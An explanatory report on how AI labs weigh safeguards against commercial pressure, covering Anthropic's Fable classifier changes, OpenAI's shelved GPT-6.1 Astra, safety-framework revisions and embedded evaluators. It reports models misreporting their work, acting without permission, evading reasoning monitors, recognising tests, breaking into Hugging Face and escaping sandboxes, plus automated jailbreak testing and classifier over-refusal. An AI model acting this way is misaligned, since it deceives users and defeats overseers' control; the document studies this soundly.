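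Anthropic gave no comparable figure for safety. It checked that the new classifier would still "generally" catch harmful requests and research-level ones, but didn't publish the share of these requests that the old or new classifier missed.

### What customers got in September and November

Anthropic presented Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, partly as a response to customers' complaints about price, data retention and safeguards. Anthropic had a commercial reason to respond. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the safeguards' interventions. Anthropic already sold a less restricted model, Opus 5, which handed cybersecurity requests to another model less often than Fable 5 did, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*.

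Anthropic told users of Claude Code, its programming tool, to expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Part of the reduction came from a more accurate classifier, and the rest came from a rule change that let Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities in source code, the human-readable form of a program. Anthropic still sent three kinds of work to an Opus model: penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission), writing code to exploit vulnerabilities, and searching compiled programs for flaws. It treats compiled programs differently because defenders usually have their own source code, while attackers often don't.

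The rule change affects how to read the 60%. In July, Anthropic aimed to stop Fable from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models couldn't find. Anthropic describes the September rules as allowing searches of source code, but doesn't repeat that limit. If the limit is gone, some of the "false positives" that disappeared were requests the July rules were meant to block.

Anthropic measured the 60% reduction against Fable 5's "previous" safeguards, presumably the stricter July version, so the reduction since launch is probably smaller. For example, if a group of programmers met 100 interventions a week at launch and 125 after July, a 60% cut would bring them down to 50, a 50% reduction from launch. Nobody outside the company knows how large the July increase was. The Anthropic system card confirms that Fable 5.1 produces fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch, though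 its safeguards still trigger more often than Opus 5's.

Data retention, a separate safeguard, also met opposition because many businesses don't want a supplier to keep their data. In June, Anthropic had required all traffic to models of this class to be stored for 30 days so that it could detect attacks spread over many requests and find false positives. In September, the company announced a system that stores the data in the customer's own cloud, where by default the customer does any human review. Until that system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5.1 with no data retention.

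For professionals whose work stayed blocked, Anthropic offered verified access to Mythos, the same model with looser safeguards. A better classifier can't fully solve their problem, because a security tester and a criminal may type the same request. The difference is who they are and whether the network's owner has given permission. In June, Anthropic planned to admit a small number of biology researchers. By September its Life Sciences Verification Program, developed with the US government, had enrolled its first participants, and a similar programme for security work was due to add Mythos soon. Under this approach, professionals have to apply for access instead of having their requests blocked, and some are left out. Mythos 5.1, for example, was at first available only to organisations in the United States.

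Version 5.2 followed on 9 November. Anthropic kept strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable, expanded both verification programmes, and cut the price by a fifth.

### Sharper or looser?

Over these months, complaints may have helped Anthropic find and correct its classifiers' mistakes, or the company may have let more dangerous requests through to keep its customers. Either would produce a large fall in false positives, so the 85% and 60% figures can't show which explanation is right.

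Suppose a classifier screens 10,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. At launch it blocks 1,000 harmless requests and misses one harmful request. The lab then changes it to block 85% fewer harmless requests, which it could do in three ways.

| Classifier | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests missed, by the launch rules | Harmful requests missed, by its own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 1,000 | 1 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
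| Better at telling requests apart | 150 | 1 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
| Set to flag less | 150 | 10 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Retrained on narrower rules | 150 | 21 of 100 | 1 of 80 |

In the last row, the lab has reclassified 20 of the 100 harmful requests as acceptable. The classifier looks almost as good as before when measured against the new rules. Allowing those 20 requests might be right if they mostly help defenders, but it doesn't make the classifier more accurate.

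The best published evidence supports the first reading, at least for hacking. In the Anthropic system card for version 5.1, the classifiers did so well on a set of harmful cybersecurity requests that the test could not show further improvement. An automated attacker also had about as much trouble with Fable 5.1 as with Fable 5. Anthropic had changed the tasks since June, so the old 5.4% figure isn't comparable, but it ran both models on the new version. These results make a large drop in protection unlikely. They are weaker evidence against a small drop, and Anthropic designed and ran the tests itself.

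Fable 5.1 did worse than Fable 5 on one measure. With the classifiers off and no added instructions, it gave harmful answers to 5.3% of the harmful requests in a test covering 16 policy areas, compared with 3.1% for Fable 5. In the Claude.ai app, where the model has standing instructions for handling such requests, the rate was about 0.5% for both. The difference concerns the model's own training rather than the classifiers customers had complained about, so it isn't evidence that complaints led to looser safeguards. It does show that a release can improve one layer of safeguards while making another worse.

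The second reading also has support. Anthropic relaxed the rule on source code and let some customers opt out of data retention, and it linked both changes to what customers wanted. The first change also had a respectable safety argument, since security experts have long held that defenders gain more than attackers when people find and report flaws. The temporary exemption from data retention is harder to defend on safety grounds. In June the company had called this data useful against complex new attacks, yet it gave up the data from exempted customers before the replacement was ready.

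The timing suggests that commercial pressure alone doesn't explain the changes. Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public just over a week before it launched Fable 5, so investors' expectations were already a concern when it chose its strictest settings. It also promised on launch day to reduce false positives. Before most users had tried the model, Axios reported that Dianne Na Penn, a head of product at the company, expected the same. Complaints may have changed the order and speed of the work, but Anthropic would probably have made some version of these changes without them, except for the change to the hidden safeguard.

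Both readings can be true, because the fear of losing customers is also a good reason to pay for a better classifier. The biology change seems mostly to have improved accuracy, although this is uncertain because the error rates are missing. The cybersecurity change improved accuracy and also loosened the rule. On data retention, Anthropic simply gave some customers what they asked for.

To improve on this, an outside tester would need a fixed set of requests, labelled harmful or harmless under the June rules, and access to each version of the classifiers. Running the set through every version would show what share of the harmful requests each one missed. Relabelling the requests under the September rules would show how much of the 60% came from redefining harm.

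Anthropic could also run the retired June classifier on a sample of current traffic, without blocking anything, and have reviewers grade the requests it would have blocked but the new classifier allows. If nearly all were harmless, the complaints led to more precise safeguards. Reviewers would need stored conversations, so they couldn't grade requests from customers who now use Fable with no data retention.

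## When do labs delay a release, and when do they relax their own rules?

Anthropic released Fable 5 with crude filters because better ones would have taken weeks or months. In September 2026, OpenAI had a flawed model close to launch and decided not to release it at all.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to put GPT-6.1 Astra into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had scrapped the release after its researchers raised concerns during internal testing (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). OpenAI confirmed this the same day, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

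The model was better than OpenAI's earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done. For example, such a model might tell a programmer that its bug fix had passed every test when it never ran the tests. Jain said the model also went ahead with tasks without asking permission more often, at times using outside tools that might be unsafe.

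Both faults also make the product worse, since customers can't hand a long task to an agent whose reports they don't trust. OpenAI therefore had both a commercial and a safety reason to hold the model back. It was also keeping a promise it made after GPT-4o's launch that deception would block future releases.

The delay probably cost OpenAI less than it seems. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, so customers already had a model less than a month old. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers the next Astra model, came out on 17 November, which is 17 to 47 days later than an October launch. Suppose the selfish lab from the earlier example, with sales of $10 billion a year, delays a model by 47 days. An executive who counts all sales in that time as lost would estimate the loss at nearly $1.3 billion. But if the old model stays on sale and the new one would have raised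 sales by 5%, the loss is about $64 million.

The replacement may not have behaved much better. The blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews OpenAI's results, in which GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI found that the new model was easier to trick into answering harmful requests, and to compensate, the company changed which requests the model refuses.

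Leaving out known obstacles is close to the dishonesty that stopped the release of GPT-6.1. OpenAI may have released this model because the fault was milder, or because it was less willing to skip a second release in a row. Both models' scores on the same tests would help show which. Mowshowitz thinks that even equal scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because the tests become more misleading and the problem gets harder as models improve.

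### What OpenAI paused in August

News reports that OpenAI paused a large training run in August 2026 are roughly right, but its own documents describe several pauses.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, describes how the company paused staff access to a model trained for very long tasks after it failed in ways that the pre-deployment tests had missed. Then OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In response, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. Staff checked each kind of work before letting it resume.

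On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for hacking. A model at this level can, for instance, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements, before it had established whether Astra was that capable.

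The two-week training pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good attempts, on the latest models OpenAI meant to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold while the company trained smaller models and checked its safeguards. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* noted that in August OpenAI gave no date for going ahead with that run.

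Astra's own delay was short. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did reach the Critical level. It released GPT-6 Astra with stronger safeguards two days later, 27 days after the first announcement.

OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no total in money or time. It has also described the pause as hurting its competitive position, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Outsiders mostly can't check OpenAI's account against the actual expense and delay.

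There is better evidence of what OpenAI gained. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, describes how the company used its strongest models to attack the rebuilt training environment. The models found ways out of hardened virtual machines (sealed-off simulated computers) and new paths to the internet. OpenAI could look for such holes before it resumed frontier training, a benefit that a count of lost weeks leaves out.

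The company was also under political pressure. According to TechSpot, Senator Bernie Sanders had warned AI companies that the Senate would act if they didn't slow down, and OpenAI announced its slowdown little more than a week later. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June the Trump administration had asked OpenAI to stagger the release of an earlier model, GPT-5.6, and to let the government approve access customer by customer. OpenAI could reasonably have expected harsher government action if a Critical model caused an incident.

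OpenAI has since delayed releases more regularly. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, acknowledges that the company's stricter requirements slow releases down.

### Anthropic waits with Mythos

Anthropic had made a similar choice in April 2026. It cited a leap in hacking ability and gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so they could find and fix flaws in their own software before such models became widely available.

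The research group Epoch AI later reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but couldn't tell how much better the model was at finding them in practice. A lab with a lead that size risks less by waiting, because customers can't buy an equally good model elsewhere. Fable 5 followed within three months, so Anthropic probably gave up only part of its lead.

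### What a safety framework commits a lab to

Most of these decisions came under written rules. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares different companies' rules in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In these policies, labs commonly promise to halt development if a dangerous capability appears before the safeguards for it are ready. The policies also commonly set out when the lab will test its models, how it will avoid underestimating their capabilities, and how the policy can be changed.

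Such a framework commits a lab to less than it may seem to. For example, OpenAI's own leadership decides which safeguards are sufficient. When the company released GPT-5.5, the UK's AI Security Institute could not properly test whether the final safeguards worked. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) complained that the public had only OpenAI's word that they did, although OpenAI reported that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix.

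A lab can also rewrite the promise. OpenAI and Anthropic have both done so, and both gave competitors as a reason.

### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, allowed the company to deploy a model only if its risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower, regardless of what other labs did.

In April 2025 OpenAI added an exception to its own safeguard requirements, writing that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed, and it must publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It must also judge that the change doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and its safeguards must still protect people better than the other developer's.

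The reasoning is that a safeguard does less good once people can get the same help elsewhere. Suppose an OpenAI classifier prevents 100 attacks a year. A rival then releases an equally capable model with no classifier, and the people behind 90 of those attacks switch to it. OpenAI's classifier now prevents only 10 attacks a year, but it still wrongly flags as many programmers' requests as before.

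This argument works for misuse but not for a model that misbehaves by itself. If GPT-6.1 Astra misleads its users about what it has done, it harms them just as much whether or not another company's model does the same. OpenAI's exception would be much easier to defend if it applied only where attackers can switch to another model.

Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, criticized the clause and warned of a race to the bottom (Fortune, 2025). The last condition is meant to prevent one, but it ties OpenAI's minimum safeguards to those of its least careful competitor. If safeguards could be scored from 0 to 100, and a rival released a dangerous model at 20, OpenAI could drop from 80 to 21 and still be more protective than that rival. Only the condition about overall risk could prevent this, and OpenAI would also judge whether that condition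 was met.

The clause also makes the decision depend on what a lab believes about a competitor's safeguards. A lab rarely knows exactly what a competitor has installed, and one that is losing customers to that competitor may be too quick to assume its safeguards are inadequate. OpenAI doesn't seem to have announced any use of the clause so far.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a similar escape clause. In the February 2025 version, the company wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. OpenAI is more specific about exceptions, saying when it would make one and promising to announce it.

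### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause alone

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to contain the firmest promise to pause or delay. In the first version, from 2023, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safety measures fell behind. In 2024 it added an exception for cases where rivals were careless, but kept the basic promise.

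In February 2026 Anthropic dropped it. Time magazine reported that month that, under the new policy, Anthropic promises to delay development if its leaders believe both that it is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. It also promises to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts and to publish regular reports on its models' risks.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
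| OpenAI, April 2025 | No exception for what rivals do | May lower its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Pause or delay whenever safety measures fall behind | Delay if Anthropic leads the race and the risk of catastrophe is significant |

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that the company would help nobody by stopping training while its competitors carried on. Tan's model of racing rests on the same assumption. But if a leading lab stopped, a rival might stop in response, or a government might act.

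Chris Painter of METR, who had seen an early draft, found the change understandable but a bad sign. He took it to mean that methods for assessing risk were not keeping up with the models. He also worried that without fixed thresholds, the danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm.

The new promise is harder to break because it applies in fewer situations. It never requires a lab in second place to delay, however dangerous its model is. Leading labs often disagree about who is ahead, so each could sincerely believe that another lab is the one that has to delay.

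Two months later, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public. This decision is consistent with the policy change if Anthropic mainly objects to waiting when it is behind, since with Mythos it was well ahead in hacking ability.

### Why some releases stopped and others didn't

| Case | Harm | Evidence before the decision | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Flattery and bad advice | Testers' unease against good user ratings | Released, then withdrawn |
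| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Hacking by users | A leap in hacking ability | Restricted to selected organisations |
| Astra, August 2026 | Hacking, by users or by the model itself | "Critical" level not ruled out | Work paused, released in September |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Dishonest reports and unauthorised actions | Worse than its predecessor in both respects | Not released |

The clearest difference is in the evidence available to the people deciding. In all three cases from 2026, they had a test result that they could compare with a threshold or an earlier model, but with GPT-4o they had only an impression to set against favourable figures. A test result needn't be conclusive to affect the decision. Axios' *Exclusive: OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI slowed work on Astra because its framework required it. By then, the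 company had found only that it couldn't rule out the worst level.

The kind of harm explains less. Both labs delayed over hacking, although it mostly hurts outsiders and the economic models imply that competing labs would neglect it. But by August the government had taken Fable 5 off the market for 19 days, so OpenAI could expect a hacking scandal to hurt its own business too. Anthropic restricted Mythos in April, before that suspension, so it can't have been reacting to it.

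Strong rivals didn't prevent short delays either. Customers could already buy Fable 5 when OpenAI paused work on Astra, and Anthropic had just released Fable 5.1 when OpenAI gave up GPT-6.1. Competition mattered more in the decisions about written rules. One likely reason is that a lab can roughly estimate the cost of a few weeks' delay, whereas keeping a promise to stop for as long as necessary could put it out of business. Executives who accept a short delay may well refuse to make that promise, even if they never expect to have to keep it.

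Formal authority to stop a release seems to have changed little. At OpenAI, leadership made the final decision in 2025 and still does, but the findings that can stop a model have changed. By the time of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had introduced an alignment test that a model must pass before staff can use it internally. With such a test, a safety team doesn't have to win an argument with the product team over forecast sales each time.

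These explanations are tentative because they rest on four cases from two companies. Tests improved, political pressure grew, and models became more capable between April 2025 and September 2026, so the cases can't separate their effects.

### The decisions nobody hears about

The cases above are also a biased sample. When a lab delays a famous model, it has to explain why, and it may get credit for caution. If a team cuts a test from two weeks to three days, or sets a classifier to flag less, it may not announce the change, and outsiders may not see it unless something goes wrong.

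Suppose labs make 40 important decisions in a year, delaying a release for safety in 20 and dropping a safeguard in the other 20. If the public learns of 15 delays but only 2 dropped safeguards, labs will look careful in 88% of the known cases, although they were careful in only half of the 40 decisions.

OpenAI had reasons to want its caution known. Five days before the news about GPT-6.1, Sam Altman told the UN Security Council that the company would slow down, and he called for global standards (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). On the day of the news, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that labs should have to document their safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A company that wants its rivals to accept such rules benefits from showing that it has already made sacrifices.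 That incentive affects which sacrifices people hear about, though it doesn't make them less real.

The public record can also make labs look less cautious than they are. Lawsuits and leaks expose the worst decisions, such as those about GPT-4o and Meta's chatbots, while a lab that postpones a minor update for another week of testing has no reason to tell anyone. *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios, 2026) describes the August slowdown as possibly the first "public example" of a frontier lab slowing a model because of cyber concerns. Earlier cases may have stayed private.

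## What makes a lab more likely to keep a costly safeguard?

Bad test results helped persuade labs to hold models back in 2026, and fear of government action probably did too. People have proposed several ways to make such decisions more common. Some would change a safeguard's actual drawbacks or what decision-makers believe about them, while others would change who pays for harm.

### Make the safeguard cheaper

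The most direct remedy is to reduce the safeguard's actual burden on the lab. Tice and colleagues advise researchers to design safety techniques that fit into the training labs already do. Their own technique, which trains models on documents about well-behaved AI, needs no new algorithm and no filtering of the training text. It also works when labs add the documents late. After post-training, models that had seen them throughout pretraining chose the harmful action 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for models that saw them only in the last 1% of training before post-training.

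This shows that the technique is cheap, but not that labs adopt cheap techniques. Anthropic extended its classifiers to cover hacking after making them much cheaper to run, but its models had also become better at hacking, which was a sufficient reason by itself.

A safeguard that barely reduces performance can also be weak. Tice and colleagues tested small models on simple choices between two written options, and they warn against assuming that the technique alone makes a system safe. The technique also failed to prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples starts behaving badly more generally.

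### Publish results with and without the safeguard

FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, wants to improve what labs measure and report. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) proposes that companies test each model both before and after adding safeguards. The first test shows what the model could do if someone got around the safeguards, and the second shows whether the safeguards work. Most companies at the time reported only one of the two.

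The researchers tried the idea on four models. They couldn't get versions without safeguards, so they used harmless-looking chemistry questions to estimate each model's dangerous knowledge, then rewrote the questions as requests a weapon-maker might send. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 scored about the same on the original questions, answering 70 to 75% correctly. But GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests, and o1 with fewer than 15%. Judged only by their knowledge scores, the two models would have seemed equally risky.

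The proposal covers danger and refusals but not lost usefulness, so it wouldn't by itself correct an exaggerated estimate of the alignment tax. A lab would also have to publish scores on harmless tasks with and without the safeguard, as Anthropic did for Fable and Mythos. Even then, the lab could choose tests on which the safeguard rarely interferes.

### The objection that cheap safeguards will win

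If labs learn that some safeguards barely reduce performance, they may adopt those and consider the problem solved. The usual reply is that labs should report both how well a safeguard works and how much it reduces performance.

In Huang and colleagues' results for the reasoning model s1.1-32B, training on SafeChain lowered the average exam score by 7.1 points and the rate of harmful answers by 29.6 points. Training on DirectRefusal lowered them by 30.9 and 59.6 points. A manager who saw only the exam scores would pick SafeChain. So would one who compared the drop in harmful answers per exam point lost, which was 4.2 points for SafeChain and 1.9 for DirectRefusal. But the model trained on SafeChain still answers nearly a third of harmful questions.

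A lab should therefore decide how much protection the model needs before looking for the least burdensome safeguard that provides it. If it chooses the safeguard first, it could end up in the "dangerous valley", with a model just safe enough to be worth releasing. Setting a minimum level of protection is hard when the benefit is uncertain, as it was for many of the IBM developers.

### Tell labs about measures that pay for themselves

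An "alignment windfall", the opposite of an alignment tax, is a safety measure that a company expects to raise its profits within the next 3 to 12 months. Training on people's preferences is the standard example. Another is a research assistant that splits a question into small steps a person can check. Customers value this when their reputation depends on the answer.

Supporters of the idea argue that companies choose the most profitable option they know of, so a lab may miss a windfall because nobody there has heard of it. The remedy aims to change how costly a safeguard seems. Mittal and colleagues mention a study that offers some support, in which wording alone changed how much managers invested.

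A lab that discovers a safeguard with commercial benefits has a reason to hide it from its rivals, so knowledge of it may spread slowly. Such safeguards also tend to prevent only the harm that customers notice, and a lab that has learned to expect commercial benefits from safety may find it easier to drop the measures that don't provide them.

### Give a behavioural test the power to stop a launch

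A launch-blocking test turns a reported harm into a result that decision-makers can't simply set aside. OpenAI promised after the GPT-4o affair to block launches over bad behaviour, and dishonesty later helped stop the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, though this may not have been entirely because of the promise.

The value of such a test depends on its questions and pass mark, and the lab chooses both. Staff under pressure to launch may train a model until it passes without improving its behaviour outside the test. This problem is worse when a model can distinguish tests from ordinary use.

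A test at launch can also come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final model could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it hoped to do the earlier testing itself, but OpenAI's agents did cause the damage before any launch.

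### Name one person responsible for safety

When several people could deal with a problem, each may leave it to the others. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether teams of AI agents do the same, and whether putting one agent in charge of safety helps.

In the main task, agents wrote software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had 400 patient records to learn from, and the researchers tested the software on another 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents had a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a business goal of spending at most $1,000 per patient.

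No software could meet both goals, so the agents had to choose what to give up. Even a program that treated 27 of the 28 patients and nobody else would spend $1,445 per patient.

The researchers compared one agent working alone with a team of a manager and eight programmers who each wrote one part. They ran each arrangement about 30 times on each of five Claude models. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's catch rate was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and only 5 and 1 points for the remaining two.

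They then changed how the team worked. In one version, the manager made one programmer the safety lead, who could alter any file to make the whole system safe. In another, the manager wrote a document setting out the safety requirements. In a second task, teams recommended news articles and had to balance a limit on misinformation against a target for views. The table shows the improvement over an ordinary team, in percentage points, averaged over the five models.

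| Arrangement | Sepsis cases caught | Recommended articles free of misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | +24.1 | +12.4 |
| Team with group chat | +12.5 | +4.3 |
| Team with safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| Team with safety document | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Team with both lead and document | +31.8 | +8.5 |

The lead alone made up the whole difference on sepsis but did almost nothing for the news recommender. The lead and the document together worked most reliably. With Mythos Preview, they raised the share of sepsis cases caught by 84 percentage points, so the ordinary team must have caught fewer than one case in six.

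Asking agents to review one another's work didn't reliably help, and neither did telling every programmer to take personal responsibility for safety. Shared responsibility seems to have worked better among production managers in the Ontario factories, but they had their own areas to look after and their promotion depended partly on the results, whereas the agents were only given an instruction.

The safety lead seems to work mainly by changing what the team finds out. In the sepsis runs, only about 27% of ordinary teams had an agent that noticed the software was missing patients. Testing the whole system, noticing the harm and trying to fix it accounted for 76% of the lead's benefit, but only 6% of the document's. The document probably just made each programmer more cautious. The researchers assigned the arrangements at random but only observed these behaviours, so the 76% is less certain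 than the benefit itself.

Human staff may well respond differently. AI developers train agents to stay within their instructions, so the agents may be unusually willing to ignore a problem in someone else's file. The agents also had no salary or career at stake, and nobody overruled the safety lead when the patients' care went over budget. At OpenAI, by contrast, executives launched HH despite a warning from the Model Behavior team. Having a human safety lead could also make colleagues less careful over the years, because safety would be somebody else's job.

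Srinivasan and colleagues took the idea from research on people, including studies of the Challenger space shuttle disaster, so the problem isn't unique to AI. Their results apply most directly to labs' own teams of AI agents, although the experiments covered only Claude models. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Anthropic already uses AI to speed up model development significantly.

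### Let outside assessors work inside the lab

A safety lead still works for the lab, but outside evaluators with lasting access like an employee's could correct what the lab reports about its safeguards. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that every leading AI company grant such access, and Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI.

Anthropic announced on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment and desks. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto what they publish but can require them to remove certain sensitive information.

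The first results came three weeks later and showed both the strengths and weaknesses of the arrangement. Anthropic had published a report on the risk that AI would speed up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public would probably not have learned this from Anthropic.

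However, readers can't check most of the reasoning in the accompanying study. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR was at least able to disclose the removal and describe the kinds of evidence that were missing.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four organisations:

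- **Apollo Research** has six people there for four months, looking for signs that models undermine human control.
- **METR** is examining OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for bad behaviour that the company's own tests may have missed.
- **Transluce** is spending six weeks on how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and manipulation, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
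- **Goodfire** is studying the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's publishing terms. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential material, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

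Critics told NPR that assessors have far less access than an employee. Assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with staff the company hasn't approved in advance, and they can't read its internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time.

The lack of Slack access could matter a lot, because an assessor who saw only OpenAI's test records before the GPT-4o update would have missed the reported Slack discussion of the model's flattery.

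Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, makes the more basic objection that METR has too few staff, that it has close social ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes. Bank supervisors, to whom Amodei compared the assessors, have legal powers that METR lacks. METR's later disagreement with Anthropic suggests that it can be independent in practice, but they disagreed about a warning threshold for models whose risk both considered low, and METR hasn't yet had to oppose a profitable launch.

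The announced assessments may stop a lab from underestimating a danger, but none of them measures how much a safeguard reduces usefulness. Executives who have overestimated an alignment tax therefore won't learn that from the assessments.

### Make the lab pay for the harm

Liability and inspection work even when executives know a safeguard's true cost, because they shift the harm onto the lab. Liability makes the lab pay after an accident, and an inspector can penalise it before one happens. The best evidence is still the Californian study of random workplace inspections, which found that inspections reduced injuries with no detectable loss of jobs or sales.

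A factory inspector can look for a missing machine guard, but there is no agreed equivalent for an AI model. Courts can hold a lab liable, but they can't collect $49 billion from a lab that doesn't have it, so bankruptcy limits how much of a catastrophe's damage the lab expects to pay for.

Minimum safety rules can work before an accident happens. In Tsoy's model, they raise safety investment whether they apply to the AI provider or to the businesses that use its system. Strict rules also cut profits, which could slow the adoption of AI or drive the provider out of the market. Tsoy mentions an earlier model in which weak rules made firms invest less, but doesn't find this effect once competition and bargaining over fees are included. Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophes, the harm for which outside rules matter most.

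### Agree to slow down together

If every lab waits, none loses customers to a rival that went ahead, so an agreement to wait reduces what each lab actually loses by delaying. Embedded assessors could help each lab check that the others are keeping to the agreement. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms stop in time only if they can quickly see one another stop.

On 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed. Six days later, four people who pay for chatbots sued the companies in California. They argue that a deal to progress more slowly than the companies would under competition is illegal and makes their subscriptions less valuable. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs don't object to a company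 slowing down by itself.

Their distinction leaves labs with the choice that economic models suggest they will avoid. The lawsuit cites a July statement in which senior staff at several labs described "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

Amodei had foreseen the antitrust problem and asked the US government for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. Altman answered that the labs needn't wait for one, as Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports. Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could show labs which conversations are legally safe without protecting price-fixing. Customers could still sue, though, so a cautious lab might still avoid the talks.

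### Which remedy fits which problem

| Remedy | What it changes | Best evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper safeguards | True cost | Costs have fallen, but the effect on adoption is unclear |
| Results with and without safeguards | Measured and reported cost | Trial on four models, not on lab decisions |
| Alignment windfalls | Perceived cost | One briefly described study of managers |
| Launch-blocking tests | Reported harm | A few decisions at OpenAI |
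| Safety lead | Reported harm and who must act on it | Experiments with AI agents, with mixed results |
| Embedded assessors | Reported harm | Two early METR reports |
| Liability and inspection | Who bears the harm | Random inspections of workplaces |
| Agreements to slow down | True cost of delay | Economic models |

A lab that rejects a good safeguard because it overestimates the loss in performance needs more accurate measurements of that loss. When accidents mainly harm people outside the lab, an outside party has to increase the penalties the lab faces for them. In a case like GPT-4o, where the lab lacked evidence of harm, a test that could block the launch or a safety lead with real authority would have been most useful.

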